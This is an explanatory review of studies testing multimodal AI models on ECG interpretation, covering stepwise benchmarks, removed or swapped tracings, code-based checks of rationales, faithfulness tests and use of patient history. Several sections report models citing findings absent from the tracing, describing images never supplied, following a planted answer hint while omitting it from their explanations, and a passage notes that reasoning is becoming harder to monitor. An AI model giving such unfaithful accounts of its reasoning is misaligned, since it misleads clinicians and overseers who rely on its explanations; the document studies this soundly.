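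This simple formula predicts the physicians' results well. The published percentages imply that the 73 PTB-XL cases contained 861 questions, nearly 12 per case, and that Physician A answered about 94% of them correctly and Physician B about 97%. From these figures, the formula predicts completion rates of 50% and 69%. The actual rates were 56% and 71%.

The formula works less well for the language models. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 66% of the individual questions correctly, which would predict that it completed fewer than 1% of the chains, but it completed nearly 7%. The formula treats every chain as average in length and difficulty, while a weak reader's few successes probably come from the short or easy ones.

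Models also do worse on other medical tasks when questions require more reasoning steps. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that accuracy on 301 questions about health records fell as the number of steps rose from one to four. Accuracy fell even for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, although it wrote almost twice as much reasoning for the four-step questions as for the one-step ones.

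Accuracy on each type of question is more informative than the completion rate, which can be low because of modest errors at every step or because one step nearly always fails.

### Which steps fail

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers to each type of question on the same PTB-XL cases.

| Question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
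| Which criterion applies? | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Which leads show it? | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Which segment shows it? | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| What range is the measurement in? | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Do the findings establish the diagnosis? | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

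Gemini 3 Flash chose the right criterion almost as reliably as the physicians. But it correctly judged whether the finding was present only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Each measurement question offers five ranges, so guessing scores about 20%, and GEM and ECG-R1 scored only a little more. They did no better at finding the right segment, where a typical question has four options and guessing scores about 25%. Gemini 3 Flash did better on both tasks. Its measurement accuracy reached 54.6% on the MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, still far below the physicians' 92.6% and 97.2%.

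The scores for leads look better, but they may overstate how well the models read the tracing. If the finding is ST elevation in the inferior leads, a model can pick II, III and aVF from the textbook definition alone. Oh and colleagues point out that the wrong options are leads without the finding, so a careful reader can also rule them out by examining the tracing. We can't tell from a right answer which method the model used.

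The physicians' scores also help to validate the answer key. Working only from the images, the physicians chose the same range as the program for at least 92.6% of the measurements. This agreement is reassuring because the wave-marking test defined a correct boundary loosely. It also shows that the images contained the necessary detail.

Multiple-choice options could still have confused the models, so Oh and colleagues ran a version in which three models had to write out the times and measurements themselves. A time interval counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a reference interval:

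$$\frac{\text{time covered by both intervals}}{\text{time covered by either interval}} \geq 0.5$$

If the true interval lasts 100 ms, an answer of the same length passes if it is 30 ms off (70/130 = 0.54) but fails if it is 40 ms off (60/140 = 0.43). Depth and completion were slightly lower than in the multiple-choice version. On PTB-XL, ECG-R1 completed 5.8% of the chains and Gemini 3 Flash completed 6.3%. The multiple-choice options therefore did not explain the models' low completion rates.

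### Taking the ECG away

Oh and colleagues next repeated the test with no ECG, and then with an ECG from a case with a different diagnosis. A model that reads the tracing should do much worse in both conditions.

The models clearly do use the ECG for their initial diagnoses, which got much worse without the right tracing. With the right PTB-XL tracing, GEM was correct in 84.4% of cases, ECG-R1 in 85.9% and Gemini 3 Flash in 63.7%. Without an ECG, or with the wrong one, all three scored between 50% and 56%. GEM's scores without an ECG, 55.35% on PTB-XL and 50.73% on MIMIC-IV-ECG, exactly match the shares of negative cases in the two collections, so it almost certainly answered "no" every time.

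Depth, or progress through the steps, changed far less, staying at 72% to 91% of its usual value across the three models and both conditions. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG to form an overall diagnostic impression but make little use of it when locating or measuring a wave. This would explain how ECG-R1 can nearly match two physicians on the diagnosis but fail to find the supporting evidence. For example, a left bundle branch block makes the whole ECG look unusual, and a model can learn to associate that look with the diagnosis without measuring the QRS.

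The percentages for depth need some care, though, because a reader can earn much of the score without seeing the ECG. Someone who knew every criterion would get one point for the criterion, an average of half a point for guessing whether the finding was present, and a little more for lucky guesses about location. Gemini 3 Flash had a depth of 1.88 on PTB-XL with no ECG and just over 2 with the right one, a gain of less than a quarter of a point. The physicians are a better comparison. Their depth was between 3.4 and 3.8 on their subset, so seeing the tracing should add almost two points for a competent reader.

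Some of the few completed chains didn't depend on the patient's ECG either. Gemini 3 Flash still completed 5.4% of the PTB-XL chains under the strict rule and 9.2% under the lenient one when given another patient's tracing. The highest rates for any model with the right tracing were about 7% and 11%. This may be partly because more than half of the cases are negative. A substitute ECG will often lack the condition too, so a model could read it correctly and still match the answer key.

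The same controls show weaker use of images elsewhere in medicine. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. The general-purpose model Mistral Small 4 kept 87% of its correct answers, and the medical model LLaVA-Med kept all of them. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 described images that nobody had supplied and reasoned from those descriptions. Without the images, they still achieved more than half of their usual accuracy on every benchmark tested. GPT-4o responded more sensibly in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025). It scored only 3.4% on 175 image questions when the images were missing, mainly because it often refused to answer.

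### Is the test fair?

One objection is that experienced clinicians don't read ECGs this way. A cardiologist may recognise a left bundle branch block at a glance without confirming all four findings, but the benchmark counts an early diagnosis as an error. Oh and colleagues accept this criticism, and the physicians' results support it. Physician A scored 72.6% on the final decision when given all the correct findings for the PTB-XL cases, lower than the 86.3% for the initial diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.5% on the same decisions. The decision step therefore partly tests whether a reader uses the same standard as the benchmark for how much evidence is enough.

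The objection explains little of the gap between models and physicians. Even under the lenient rule, which does not penalize early diagnoses, the three models in the comparison completed less than 10% of the chains. A preference for shortcuts also does not explain a wrong answer to a direct question about the length of the QRS.

Oh and colleagues left out noisy recordings, patients with several overlapping conditions, and measurements close to a diagnostic limit, such as a PR interval of 205 ms. These exclusions make the answer key more reliable and the test easier, so the models' failures are more worrying. But passing the test would show only that a model can handle textbook cases. The benchmark also can't show whether a model expresses suitable doubt about borderline cases.

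The answer format explains much of the specialised models' failure. Given all the correct findings, ECG-R1 made the right final decision in only about 23% of cases, which is worse than chance. It often answered that further findings were required when none remained. In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues removed that option and asked for a yes or no. ECG-R1's accuracy rose to about 90%, although it still sometimes gave the removed answer. The likely cause is its training on a narrow range of instructions, but Oh and colleagues say that only a controlled comparison of prompts could confirm this.

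ECG-R1's completion rate therefore understates how well it can connect findings to a diagnosis, but this doesn't show that it can locate those findings. The model scored close to chance on the questions about segments and measurements, which have no "further findings" option. An unfamiliar format might have lowered those scores too, but the model did no better when it could write its own times and values.

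GEM's trouble with the final decision seems to be different. With the ECG and the full list of correct findings, it was right in 67% of the PTB-XL cases. With only the list, which contained everything it needed, it was right in 31%. Gemini 3 Flash scored over 90% either way. The two models would need different fixes, because GEM apparently relied on the image and made little use of the written findings, whereas Gemini could apply the rules but often couldn't obtain the findings itself.

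The benchmark's questions lead a model to each piece of evidence, but in practice a model must select what to mention when it explains a diagnosis. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) audits free-text rationales of that kind.

### Newer models and attempts at a remedy

Nobody has published results on this benchmark for the newest models, but Gao and colleagues tested a related skill, measuring QRS duration, in somewhat later models than those tested on the benchmark. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were off by an average of 14 to 20 ms. Most of the benchmark's QRS ranges are only 10 ms wide, so errors of that size would often put the answer in the wrong range.

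Two example cases suggest that the models may not have measured some of the values they reported. In one, the patient had atrial fibrillation, so there was no PR interval to measure. In the other, the PR interval was 204 ms. All three models, along with the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B, gave a PR interval of about 160 ms in both cases, which is a typical normal value. These examples don't show how often this happens, because Gao and colleagues chose them to show the strengths of their own model.

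That model, LuminaECG, was much more accurate. With only two billion parameters, it had an average error of 9 ms for the PR interval and 4.5 ms for the QRS duration. Gao and colleagues trained and tested it on images in which a separate program had already coloured the P waves green, the QRS complexes red and the T waves blue. The program had therefore done much of the work of locating the waves before the model received the ECG. The general-purpose models apparently received the same coloured images, so the colours were not enough for accurate measurement without training.

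This approach depends on the program marking the waves correctly. Gao and colleagues based theirs on NeuroKit, a free software package. When Oh and colleagues tested NeuroKit2 against expert annotations, it missed 14% of the points where a QRS complex begins, even with a tolerance of 150 ms. About a quarter of the P waves it marked were not in the annotations, although the experts had left some real P waves unmarked. LuminaECG's small errors may partly reflect agreement with its own tools, because software also computed the reference values from the signal.

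Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP-LLM*, tried to solve the problem by changing the model itself. They cite the results of Oh and colleagues as a reason to preserve more of the ECG's structure. Many encoders blend the twelve leads before the language model receives them. LEAP-LLM instead produces one summary for each lead and another for each moment in the recording, using the clinician's question to decide what each includes. A question about a heart attack can then draw on the leads facing one wall of the heart, and a question about rhythm can draw on the timing of successive beats.

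Agarwal and colleagues interfered with the summaries of particular leads and found that LEAP-LLM's diagnoses depended most on the leads that matter for each condition. This is better evidence that the model uses those leads than a plausible sentence naming them, because it tests what affects the answer. The model's accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier specialised models on one collection, and less than one point higher on two others. Those tests scored diagnoses and multiple-choice answers, so they did not establish whether LEAP-LLM can show a clinician which beat to look at or how long its QRS complex lasts.

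Finding the right beat probably matters even more in recordings that last for hours. *Holtercare-Bench* (2026), a test built on long recordings, found that existing models struggled to locate events precisely in time and that further training on such recordings improved their diagnoses.

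## Are the written explanations true, and did they produce the answer?

When researchers checked explanations against ECG signals, most contained at least one finding that the check did not confirm. It is harder to tell whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The main medical tests of this use exam questions and chest X-rays, not ECGs. In some of these tests, a hint changed the model's answer, but the model gave clinical reasons for the answer and did not mention the hint.

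### Three ways a rationale can fail

Suppose a model writes that the PR interval is 240 ms, which is above the limit of 200 ms, so the patient has first-degree AV block. For this to be a good rationale, the interval on the tracing must really be about 240 ms (perception). The rule must be right (deduction). And the model must have given the diagnosis because of the interval (faithfulness). Any one of these can fail while the other two hold:

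- The interval is really 160 ms. The model misread it, applied the right rule, and reached its answer in just the way the rationale describes.
- The interval is 240 ms and it did determine the answer, but the model concluded that the patient has left bundle branch block.
- The interval is 240 ms and the rule is right, but the model took the diagnosis from text that the ECG machine had printed in the margin. It would have given the same diagnosis if the interval had been 160 ms.

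A cardiologist who checked the tracing could detect the first two errors but not the third, in which every statement in the rationale is true. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince the reader, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's reasoning. Cardiologists who rate rationales judge their plausibility and, if they check the tracing, their truth.

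Researchers don't always use "faithful" in this sense. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues point out that models can reach the right answer through steps that misdescribe a picture, or describe the picture correctly and still get the answer wrong. They use "visual faithfulness" to mean how accurately the steps describe the picture, which is a measure of the model's perception.

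### Checking each finding with code

Xu and colleagues built a system called ECG_ReasonEval that scores perception and deduction separately. To score perception, it compares the rationale with the digital signal:

1. An agent, here Claude Opus 4.5 with the ability to run code, breaks the rationale into separate findings, such as irregular intervals between beats or ST elevation above 0.1 mV in V1.
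2. A separate neural network marks where each wave starts and ends, and supplies the average intervals and wave heights for each lead.
3. The agent writes a short Python function to test each finding and runs it on the signal. If the code crashes, the agent corrects it.
4. Each function returns true or false. The strictest score is the share of rationales in which every finding comes back true.

Xu and colleagues tested this checker on 1,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG with notes written by cardiologists, setting aside a tenth of them for tuning. The checker confirmed 83.0% of the individual findings, and every finding in 66.9% of the notes. Both figures would be 100% if the notes and the checker were perfect. The researchers then reversed descriptions in the notes, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression", so that the notes should fail the check. The checker still confirmed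 every finding in 12.4% of the altered notes.

The checker therefore failed a third of the genuine notes. Physicians reviewed the failures in the tuning set and blamed the wave-marking network for 63% of them. In another 17%, they all agreed that the cardiologist's note was wrong. One such note reported a short PR interval that the reviewers considered normal. Some failures involved borderline values, such as a QRS of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms. Others involved phrases like "within normal limits", which the code could not test without knowing the patient's age.

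The checker may also accept individual false findings more than 12.4% of the time, because that figure counts whole notes. If a reversed note contained three false findings and the checker accepted each one half the time, the note would pass in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues publish only the whole-note figure for this test.

Longer notes also score lower, as longer chains of questions did in the benchmark. At 83.0% per finding, a note with two findings would pass about 69% of the time and a note with six about 33%.

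### Comparing the logic with published criteria

To score deduction, ECG_ReasonEval compares the rationale with diagnostic criteria from four free websites: the LITFL ECG Library, ECGPedia, WikiEM and Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro extracted the criteria from the articles. The system deletes the diagnosis from the rationale, so that the name alone cannot produce a match. It then converts the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the criteria with the most similar embeddings. The score is:

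$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{retrieved criteria that belong to the correct diagnosis}}{k}$$

If the patient has atrial fibrillation and two of the five closest criteria are for atrial fibrillation, Precision@5 is 40%.

To test the system, Xu and colleagues had three physicians, including a division chief of cardiology, write their own criteria for each diagnosis. The closest match to their criteria in the database belonged to the right diagnosis 79% to 83% of the time.

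However, this score mixes deduction with perception, because it depends on the correct diagnosis rather than the model's. Suppose a patient has left bundle branch block, but a model misreads the QRS as narrow and concludes that this rules the block out. The deduction is sound, but the explanation scores badly because it resembles the criteria for a different diagnosis. A model that invents the findings of left bundle branch block for the same patient scores well.

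### What the audit found

In March 2026, Xu and colleagues published results for four models on four tasks. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med had been trained on ECG signals, and QoQ-Med is a clinical model that also takes scans and health records. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models. One task covered eight diagnoses on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and the other three used hard multiple-choice questions from ECG-QA about diagnosis, rhythm and wave shape. The table gives each model's lowest and highest score across the four tasks.

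| Model and input | Rationales with every finding confirmed | Individual findings confirmed | Deduction score (Precision@5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM, signal | 7–30% | 52–62% | 7–21% | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med, signal | 0–25% | 46–69% | 8–19% | 8–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 2–9% | 53–66% | 9–22% | 14–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 3–6% | 52–59% | 20–25% | 20–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 15–16% | 63–67% | 27–48% | 28–39% |

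Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with 15% to 16% of its rationales having all their findings confirmed on each of the four tasks. The signal-trained models did better on one task each, OpenTSLM with 30% on wave shape and QoQ-Med with 25% on rhythm, but neither exceeded 9% on any other task. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that such models are good at perception therefore rests on two results. When findings were counted individually, OpenTSLM did little better than Claude.

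The gap between Gemini's 16% and the cardiologists' 66.9% overstates the difference in descriptive accuracy, because Gemini's rationales were probably longer. If errors are independent, Gemini's scores imply about four findings per rationale. Notes of that length with the cardiologists' accuracy would pass about 47% of the time. The rates for individual findings are a fairer comparison, at 63% to 67% for Gemini and 83.0% for the cardiologists. Even by this measure, the checker could not confirm about a third of Gemini's findings.

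Xu and colleagues also compared both scores with the accuracy of the final answers. Accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (r = 0.70) but only weakly with perception (r = 0.18). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with each score, about 49% for deduction and 3% for perception. The researchers conclude that a model can classify ECGs well without perceiving the signal correctly.

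That conclusion is plausible, but the scoring method exaggerates the contrast between deduction and perception. The deduction and accuracy scores both compare the model's output with the same correct diagnosis, so they tend to correlate. The perception score comes from a checker that makes many mistakes, and random errors weaken its correlation with any other score.

### The heart attack with no Q waves

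In one example from the audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received a plot of an ECG and correctly diagnosed a heart attack, but the evidence it cited was not on the tracing. It cited deep Q waves and deep QS complexes. A Q wave is a downward wave at the start of the QRS complex, and a QS complex points downward throughout. Both can be signs of dead heart muscle, so the medical logic was right. A clinician who read only the text would have found a correct diagnosis supported by textbook evidence.

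OpenTSLM made the opposite error on another ECG. It correctly reported inverted T waves but missed that, together with the tall QRS complexes, they could indicate a thickened left ventricle. This error is easier for a clinician to work with, because they can draw the missed conclusion from the correct finding.

Because Claude's response named the heart attack before giving any reasons, Xu and colleagues infer that it predicted the diagnosis first and then made up a justification.

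Alternatively, Claude may have mistaken some other feature of the plot for Q waves and diagnosed a heart attack as a result. The finding would still be false, but the same written rationale would be faithful, because it would report what produced the answer.

The order of the sentences doesn't show whether an explanation describes what produced the diagnosis. A language model writes one token at a time, so words that come after a diagnosis cannot have influenced it, but they can still describe something that did. A cardiologist who dictates "inferior infarction, with Q waves in II, III and aVF" also states the diagnosis first, even though they saw the Q waves before speaking.

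The tests with a missing or wrong ECG give some support to Xu and colleagues' interpretation, since they suggest that models can form an overall impression of an ECG while making little use of individual waves. But those tests did not include Claude, and a pattern across thousands of cases cannot show what happened in a single case.

### Taking away the evidence a model cites

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for grading medical reasoning, observes that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why. To learn why, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes one such test. Researchers alter the input factor presented as decisive in the rationale, then compare the new answer with the one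 the rationale implies.

On an ECG, this could mean shortening the PR interval from 240 to 160 ms and changing nothing else. If the model still diagnosed first-degree AV block, its answer did not depend on the length of the interval. Software can already edit ECGs in this way, but the tests published so far in medicine have mostly involved deleting words from exam questions.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered in up to five steps and supported each step with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

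The other 90% of the steps may still have mattered, because many diagnoses rest on several clues, any one of which a careful reader could do without. If someone covered the notched R waves on an ECG with left bundle branch block, a cardiologist would probably still diagnose it from the wide QRS and the other leads. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They did not run the test on physicians, whose answers might be just as stable.

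The paper reports as further evidence that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is true of the rates it gives but misleading about the number of answers. ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right at the start, so its rate of improvement is based on only eight questions. Overall accuracy fell after deletions by one to five percentage points, depending on the model.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 questions and six models, most of them open. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In a case about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, GPT-4o mini cited both problems, but its answer changed only when the researchers removed the heart defect, not when they removed the facial features. They also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal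 changed the answer, but the syndrome does not appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what they removed.

Removing a concept the model had cited changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain many clues, so models get them right and losing one clue makes little difference. Answers changed less often on easier questions, but this fits both explanations.

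Chance may also account for some of the changes. The models did not always give the same answer when the researchers repeated a question word for word, and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM, was 73% consistent on average. A model's answer can therefore change after a deletion even if the deletion did not cause the change. Deleting phrases that the model had not cited would show how often this happens.

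### Adding a hint

Adding something to the question is often more informative, because the researchers then know what changed the answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question identifying one option as correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

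Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. The models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints, so the hint was responsible for most of the wrong answers. An explanation that gives only clinical reasons for such an answer leaves out the main cause. This omission is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than an answer that stays the same after a deletion.

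Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint. The hint was also explicit, and a model might reasonably treat a statement of the correct answer as reliable. A less obvious cue had little effect. When the correct option in the worked examples was always B, the models rarely chose B on a new question where it was wrong.

An ECG often comes with text that suggests a diagnosis, such as the machine's printed interpretation or a colleague's suspicion on the request form. A model could adopt that diagnosis and then describe waves to match. The Göttingen researchers prevented this by removing the text before testing, but it could still happen in a clinic that uploads the whole page.

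Written cues also strongly affect models that are given a medical image. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, using cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. The written cues changed the explanations more than the visual ones did. They also found that high accuracy did not guarantee a faithful explanation, and that a model could acknowledge a cue without properly using the evidence.

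An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but it can still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports experiments on general-knowledge questions that estimated how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. In several, including some with the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

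### Editing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also keep the question the same and edit the model's written reasoning. Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, lets a medical image model write its reasoning, alters one clinical detail in it, and measures whether the answer changes. With an ECG, a researcher might change "the PR interval is 240 ms" to "the PR interval is 160 ms" before the model gives its diagnosis. If the model still diagnosed first-degree AV block, its answer did not depend on the written measurement.

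If the diagnosis did change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have reasoned from the measurement or simply deferred to the text. Basu designed the experiments to separate these possibilities and found that the results depended mainly on how and where the altered text was inserted, so the same model could appear faithful in one version of the test and unfaithful in another. Models relied more on the text when Basu removed the image, and the detail they followed least was which side of the body a finding was on.

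Tests with missing or swapped images can also reveal unfaithful explanations. If the answer stays the same whatever the image, the model's description of the image cannot have produced it. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, proposes a measure of how often models describe visual evidence when their answers don't depend on the image. In *CheXthought* (2026), every model still reported findings every time it was given no chest X-ray.

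None of these experiments used ECG rationales. Agarwal and colleagues ran the closest ECG test, interfering with particular leads inside LEAP-LLM, but they did not compare the results with a written explanation.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

A model processes an ECG tracing before it writes the first word of its rationale, and it may already favour a diagnosis by then. The rationale can describe this processing but is not a record of it, and even a careful rationale leaves much of it out.

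Two recent findings about language models in general suggest that their written reasoning may become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that better initial training and some changes in model design improve this unwritten reasoning. A future model could therefore read ECGs more accurately while clinicians learned less from its rationale about how it reached the diagnosis.

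## Can the models use the patient's history and circumstances?

A short clinical history can raise a model's score on ECGs, but the tests so far don't show that models combine the history with the tracing. In one test on 50 ECGs, a history raised the accuracy of two general-purpose models by about 40 percentage points. In another, on 72 ECGs, it raised the accuracy of a customised version of ChatGPT by three points. Neither test ruled out the possibility that the models improved by answering from the history alone.

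### One tracing, several meanings

ST elevation in several neighbouring leads can mean different things in different patients. In a 60-year-old with crushing chest pain, it suggests a blocked coronary artery that doctors must open urgently. In a healthy 25-year-old at a routine check, a similar tracing is often a normal variant. If the patient has a sharp pain that eases when they sit forward, the likely cause is inflammation of the sac around the heart.

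A QTc of 510 ms is worrying in anyone, but the response depends on the patient. If the patient has just started sotalol, a rhythm drug that lengthens the QT interval, the doctor would suspect the drug and check blood potassium. If the patient is a teenager who takes no medicines and fainted while running, an inherited disorder is more likely, and relatives may need testing too.

Sometimes the missing information is an earlier ECG. A left bundle branch block that was present five years ago probably doesn't explain today's chest pain, while a new one might. A single tracing can't show whether the block is new.

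Age and sex also matter because the normal limits depend on them. An ST elevation of 0.22 mV in leads V2 and V3 is normal in a man of 30 but abnormal in a man of 50 or a woman of any age.

Bayes' rule shows how a history and a finding should combine:

$$\text{odds after the ECG} = \text{odds before the ECG} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a finding is in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose a finding is ten times as common in people having a heart attack as in people who are not. It would raise a 1% chance of a heart attack, estimated from the patient's history, to about 9%, and a 50% chance to about 91%.

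The patient's history gives the odds of a diagnosis before the ECG is read, and the likelihood ratio of the ECG findings then updates those odds. A reader who also lets the history change which findings they report counts the history twice.

### Thin and full context

Most ECG question sets give at most the patient's age, sex and notes about the recording. Full context would also include symptoms, drugs, blood tests and earlier tracings. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring RAG-driven Multimodal LLMs for Explainable ECG Interpretation*, gave their system age and sex. Other tests, including the Göttingen study, give no patient information. *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, a study of 80 patients, acknowledges that omitting the history departs from normal practice and suggests that including it might improve accuracy.

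The 85.1% positive rating for context in the *OpenTSLM* review covers only limited context. The review form had no questions about symptoms or drugs, so we can't tell from the rating whether the model would interpret ST elevation differently in a patient with chest pain.

Some of that thin context also looks wrong. *OpenTSLM* gives four example patients, aged 37, 38, 40 and 66. The notes for all four list the same four kinds of interference, followed by "extra beats detected during recording" and "pacemaker present". Pacemakers are uncommon in people around 40, so the software that turned the dataset's fields into sentences probably added these phrases whether or not they applied.

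One of the four examples is a question about what kind of extra beats the ECG shows. The notes mention extra beats, but the model answers "none", which is the dataset's correct answer. Relying on the notes would have led to an error. In another example, the model's reasons for not assessing the QT interval include the claim that a pacemaker often prolongs it. If the patient had no pacemaker, a cardiologist who could see only the notes might still have given the model credit for using the patient's background.

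Developers are starting to give models richer information about patients. *UniPACT* (2026) describes a system that turns the numbers in a patient's health record into text, combines the text with the raw ECG, and answers questions about prognosis. This is useful, but predicting prognosis is a different task from deciding what a long QT interval means in someone taking sotalol.

### The same ECGs with and without a history

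The most direct way to test whether models use context is to keep the ECG fixed and change the history. One study did this with ChatGPT (the small 4o mini model) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 50 ECGs from six groups: normal, coronary disease, thickened chambers, conduction block, abnormal rhythms, and rare or miscellaneous conditions. Each model read every ECG once as an image alone, as a patient might submit it, and once with a brief history. A second study, by Umit and colleagues, used 72 ECGs from a hospital emergency department. Ten emergency specialists and ECG Reader-GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, read them first without and then with the patient's history. ECG Reader-GPT repeated the task in ten separate sessions.

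| Reader | ECGs | Correct without history | Correct with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (4o mini) | 50 | 16% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 20% | 62% |
| ECG Reader-GPT | 72 | 24% | 27% |
| Emergency specialists | 72 | 77% | 79% |

The gains in the first test are too large to be due to chance. Its published test statistics imply that, when given the history, Gemini corrected 24 of its wrong readings and made three correct ones wrong, while ChatGPT corrected 21 and made two wrong.

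The most likely explanation is that the history revealed much of the answer. Without it, the models were right on only eight and ten of the 50 ECGs, so they can't have got much from the images. A history of chest pain on exertion points towards coronary disease even without an ECG. A third condition, with the history but no ECG, would have shown how much the history contributed by itself. If Gemini had scored 60% from the history alone, the ECG would have added almost nothing.

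Four clinicians also read the 50 ECGs. The cardiologist scored 78%, the emergency physician 64%, and two general practitioners 58% and 54%. Gemini's 62% is close to the emergency physician's score, but the comparison is fair only if the clinicians had the same patient histories as Gemini, and the published summary does not include that detail.

Umit and colleagues' test provides a better check on how much the histories revealed, because the same specialists read the ECGs with and without them. The specialists gained only two points with the histories, so the histories probably contained few details that revealed the answers, or the specialists had already found most of what the ECGs could show. ECG Reader-GPT gained only three points, although it had far more room to improve. Two cardiologists scored all the answers without knowing which came from the model.

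ECG Reader-GPT had done much better on a quiz. In a summary for JournalFeed, Burger reports that it answered a median of 39.5 out of 50 questions correctly, compared with 41.5 for the emergency physicians and 26 for GPT-4o. The gap between that score and its 24% on hospital ECGs is another reason to distrust quiz scores as a guide to clinical use.

Full clinical context doesn't make up for a misread tracing. According to *Evaluating GPT-4’s role in critical patient management in emergency departments*, GPT-4 managed emergency cases better when the task did not include reading an ECG. It did fairly well on simple tracings, but misreading complex rhythms or subtle ischaemia led to serious treatment errors.

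### When the wording of the question gives the answer

Even when no history is given, a model can ignore the ECG if the question hints at the answer. In *De-biased Multimodal Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found such hints in ECG-QA, the set of questions built on the PTB-XL recordings. Of the ECGs paired with the question "Is there anything unusual in this ECG?", 81.4% were normal, compared with only 13.3% of those paired with a question about ischaemia in the anterior leads. A model could therefore learn that broad questions usually go with normal ECGs and specific ones with abnormal ECGs.

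Li and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram in which $X$ is the input (the ECG and the question), $Y$ is the answer, and $C$ is how ill the patient is. They propose that illness affects both $X$ and $Y$, because sick people know more about their disease, ask more specific questions and have more abnormal ECGs. As a confounder, $C$ creates a second route between input and answer, $X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, which a model can exploit without reading the tracing.

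The standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, looks at the link between input and answer separately at each level of illness and then averages the results:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

The term $do(X)$ means setting the input deliberately instead of observing the inputs that occur. The weight $P(c)$ is how common each level of illness is overall, so it no longer depends on the question.

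In practice, Li and colleagues used a simpler method. For each yes-or-no question, they paired ECGs for which the answer was "yes" with ECGs for which it was "no". The question's wording therefore gave no clue to the answer, and the model had to find the difference in the tracings. They trained the model on these pairs before training it on the ordinary questions.

They then replaced each test ECG with a random one. The score of the model trained on balanced pairs fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, averaged over three kinds of yes-or-no question. A version without that training fell only from 66.9% to 64.9%, so it had been answering almost entirely from the questions. On questions about a single ECG, this second version scored 69.2% with the right tracing, barely above the 67.7% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

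The experiment is more convincing than the causal explanation behind it. ECG-QA's developers wrote its questions from templates rather than collecting them from patients, so the link between wording and answer must come from how they matched questions to ECGs. Balancing the pairs works whatever the cause of that link. The first version may also have benefited from extra training, since the balanced stage went through its data six times and the ordinary stage only twice. Li and colleagues do not describe giving the second version an equal amount of training on unbalanced data.

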